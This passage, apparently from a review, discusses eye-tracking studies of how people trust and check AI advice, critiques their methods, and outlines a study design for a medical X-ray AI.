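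The signs of these correlations need checking because the paper contains a contradiction. Trust correlated at +0.43 with using the AI's verdict across all participants, but at −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35 within the three groups, which differed only in the explanation they saw. A correlation can be negative in every group and positive overall only if the groups differ greatly in both average trust and average use of the verdicts. These groups did not differ significantly in either, so at least one set of signs is probably wrong. Participants' comments support a positive correlation. One person, for example, wrote that they had to check the AI's claims because they did not trust it. A positive correlation would also make the signs of the other two correlations plausible.

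Jingyi Sun, who co-wrote the paper, later reinterpreted the trust scale as essentially a measure of "subjective reliance" in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the study. The scale's items cover people's beliefs about the system and their intention to use it, and in Lee and See's framework an intention lies between an attitude and a behaviour. On this reading, people who said they would depend on the AI also said they had used its explanations, which is less surprising than a link between an attitude and a behaviour. The numbers are the same in the thesis and the paper, including the conflicting signs.

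Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any, but participants said the documents had influenced only 68 per cent of their decisions. An eye tracker would therefore have recorded a good deal of reading that participants did not count as use.

Written explanations also made people less likely to open all the evidence. In the group that saw only the verdict and the certainty, 83 per cent opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the groups with written explanations. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, so it is more likely that some people read less because the explanations summarised the evidence than because they trusted the AI more. A researcher who treated opening the evidence as a sign of distrust would have concluded that the explanations increased trust.

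### Predicting trust from gaze

Dechant, Lukashova-Sanz and Wahl (2023), in *In the user's eyes we find trust*, proposed using a virtual-reality game to look for gaze measures that predict trust in an AI. In the planned game, a player and an AI-controlled robot arm remove spoiled sweets from two halves of a box. The arm picks the wrong sweets in 20 per cent of rounds in one condition and 70 per cent in the other, and players rate their trust after each round.

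Dechant and colleagues describe a planned study and report no results, so their paper is not evidence that gaze predicts trust. They expect players who distrust the arm to look at it for longer and to switch more often between it and their own half of the box. But players can't correct the arm's mistakes, so watching it doesn't help them. A distrustful player who wants a high score might sensibly ignore the arm and concentrate on their own sweets. The prediction would be easier to defend if players could stop the arm before it drops a sweet.

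*Evaluating the Effects of Consequences of Error on Trust in AI-Aided Task* (2025), an eye-tracking experiment with 35 participants, addresses how the consequences of a mistake affect trust in AI. As in the driving study that put half of the drivers' pay at risk, more serious consequences can lead people to check more without any change in their trust. To attribute extra checking to lower trust, a researcher would have to show that people also expected more errors, for instance by asking them beforehand how many of the next ten recommendations they thought would be wrong.

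### Gaze and the answers of language models

Most of these experiments used advice written by researchers or produced by a simple program. People now more often get advice from chatbots and other systems built on large language models, and eye-tracking research on these systems' answers is only beginning. In *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), who were not connected with the thesis on fact-checking, had 54 people judge 12 factual claims, each with a passage of evidence. Four claims came with no advice, four with a correct answer from a language model and four with an incorrect answer of similar length and style.

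After each claim, participants rated their mental workload and their confidence in their decision. They were more confident with advice than without it. Correct advice was also associated with lower workload and more efficient gaze. The researchers then trained programs to estimate workload and confidence from fixations, eye movements and pupil size, and tested them on people whose data they had left out of training.

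The relation between gaze and these ratings depended on whether there was advice and whether it was correct. A program trained on all the data together did not work consistently across conditions. This is a serious obstacle for a system meant to help people notice bad advice, because developers would probably train it mostly on good advice. Sun and colleagues also tried a separate program for each condition, but to choose among them, a system would have to detect whether its own answer was correct, and if it could do that, it could correct the answer without tracking the user's eyes.

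The programs made better predictions for new people when they also had information about each person, including age, experience with AI and general tendency to trust technology. The study thus used trust to help interpret gaze, and did not try to predict how much people trusted a particular answer. Its participants were mostly young, and 48 of the 54 were women.

Eye tracking is simpler to use with a fixed answer beside a passage of evidence than with a conversation. Someone who doubts a chatbot can ask it a further question, which an eye tracker would record as more attention to the AI. The text also moves as the user scrolls, so the areas of interest have to move with it. The evidence is often behind a link, and Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked on one. If users don't look at the evidence, it may be only because it wasn't on the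 screen.

### Designing a study of advice

To test whether people who trust a medical AI check its recommendations less, a researcher could ask participants to diagnose each X-ray before seeing the AI's recommendation. The researcher would then know when the two conflict. However, making a diagnosis first may influence how participants respond to the recommendation. Spillner and colleagues found that people who took longer over their first choice were less likely to give it up. A comparison group could therefore skip the first diagnosis.

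The AI should give wrong advice in some cases, and the X-rays with wrong advice should differ between readers, so that the effects of bad advice can be distinguished from the effects of a difficult X-ray. If explanations vary in quality, they should be the same length and name the same number of places to inspect.

Readers would rate their trust before each block of cases, because a rating given straight after a recommendation may mostly reflect whether the reader agreed with it, as may have happened in Cao and Huang's experiment. The main gaze measure would be how long readers look at the X-ray between seeing a recommendation that contradicts them and submitting their final diagnosis. In those cases, every reader has already seen the X-ray once and has a reason to check it again. If readers with higher trust ratings spend less time on the X-ray and also accept more of the wrong recommendations,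 trust plausibly explains both. If they spend less time but reject wrong advice as often as the others do, they may just be better at reading X-rays.
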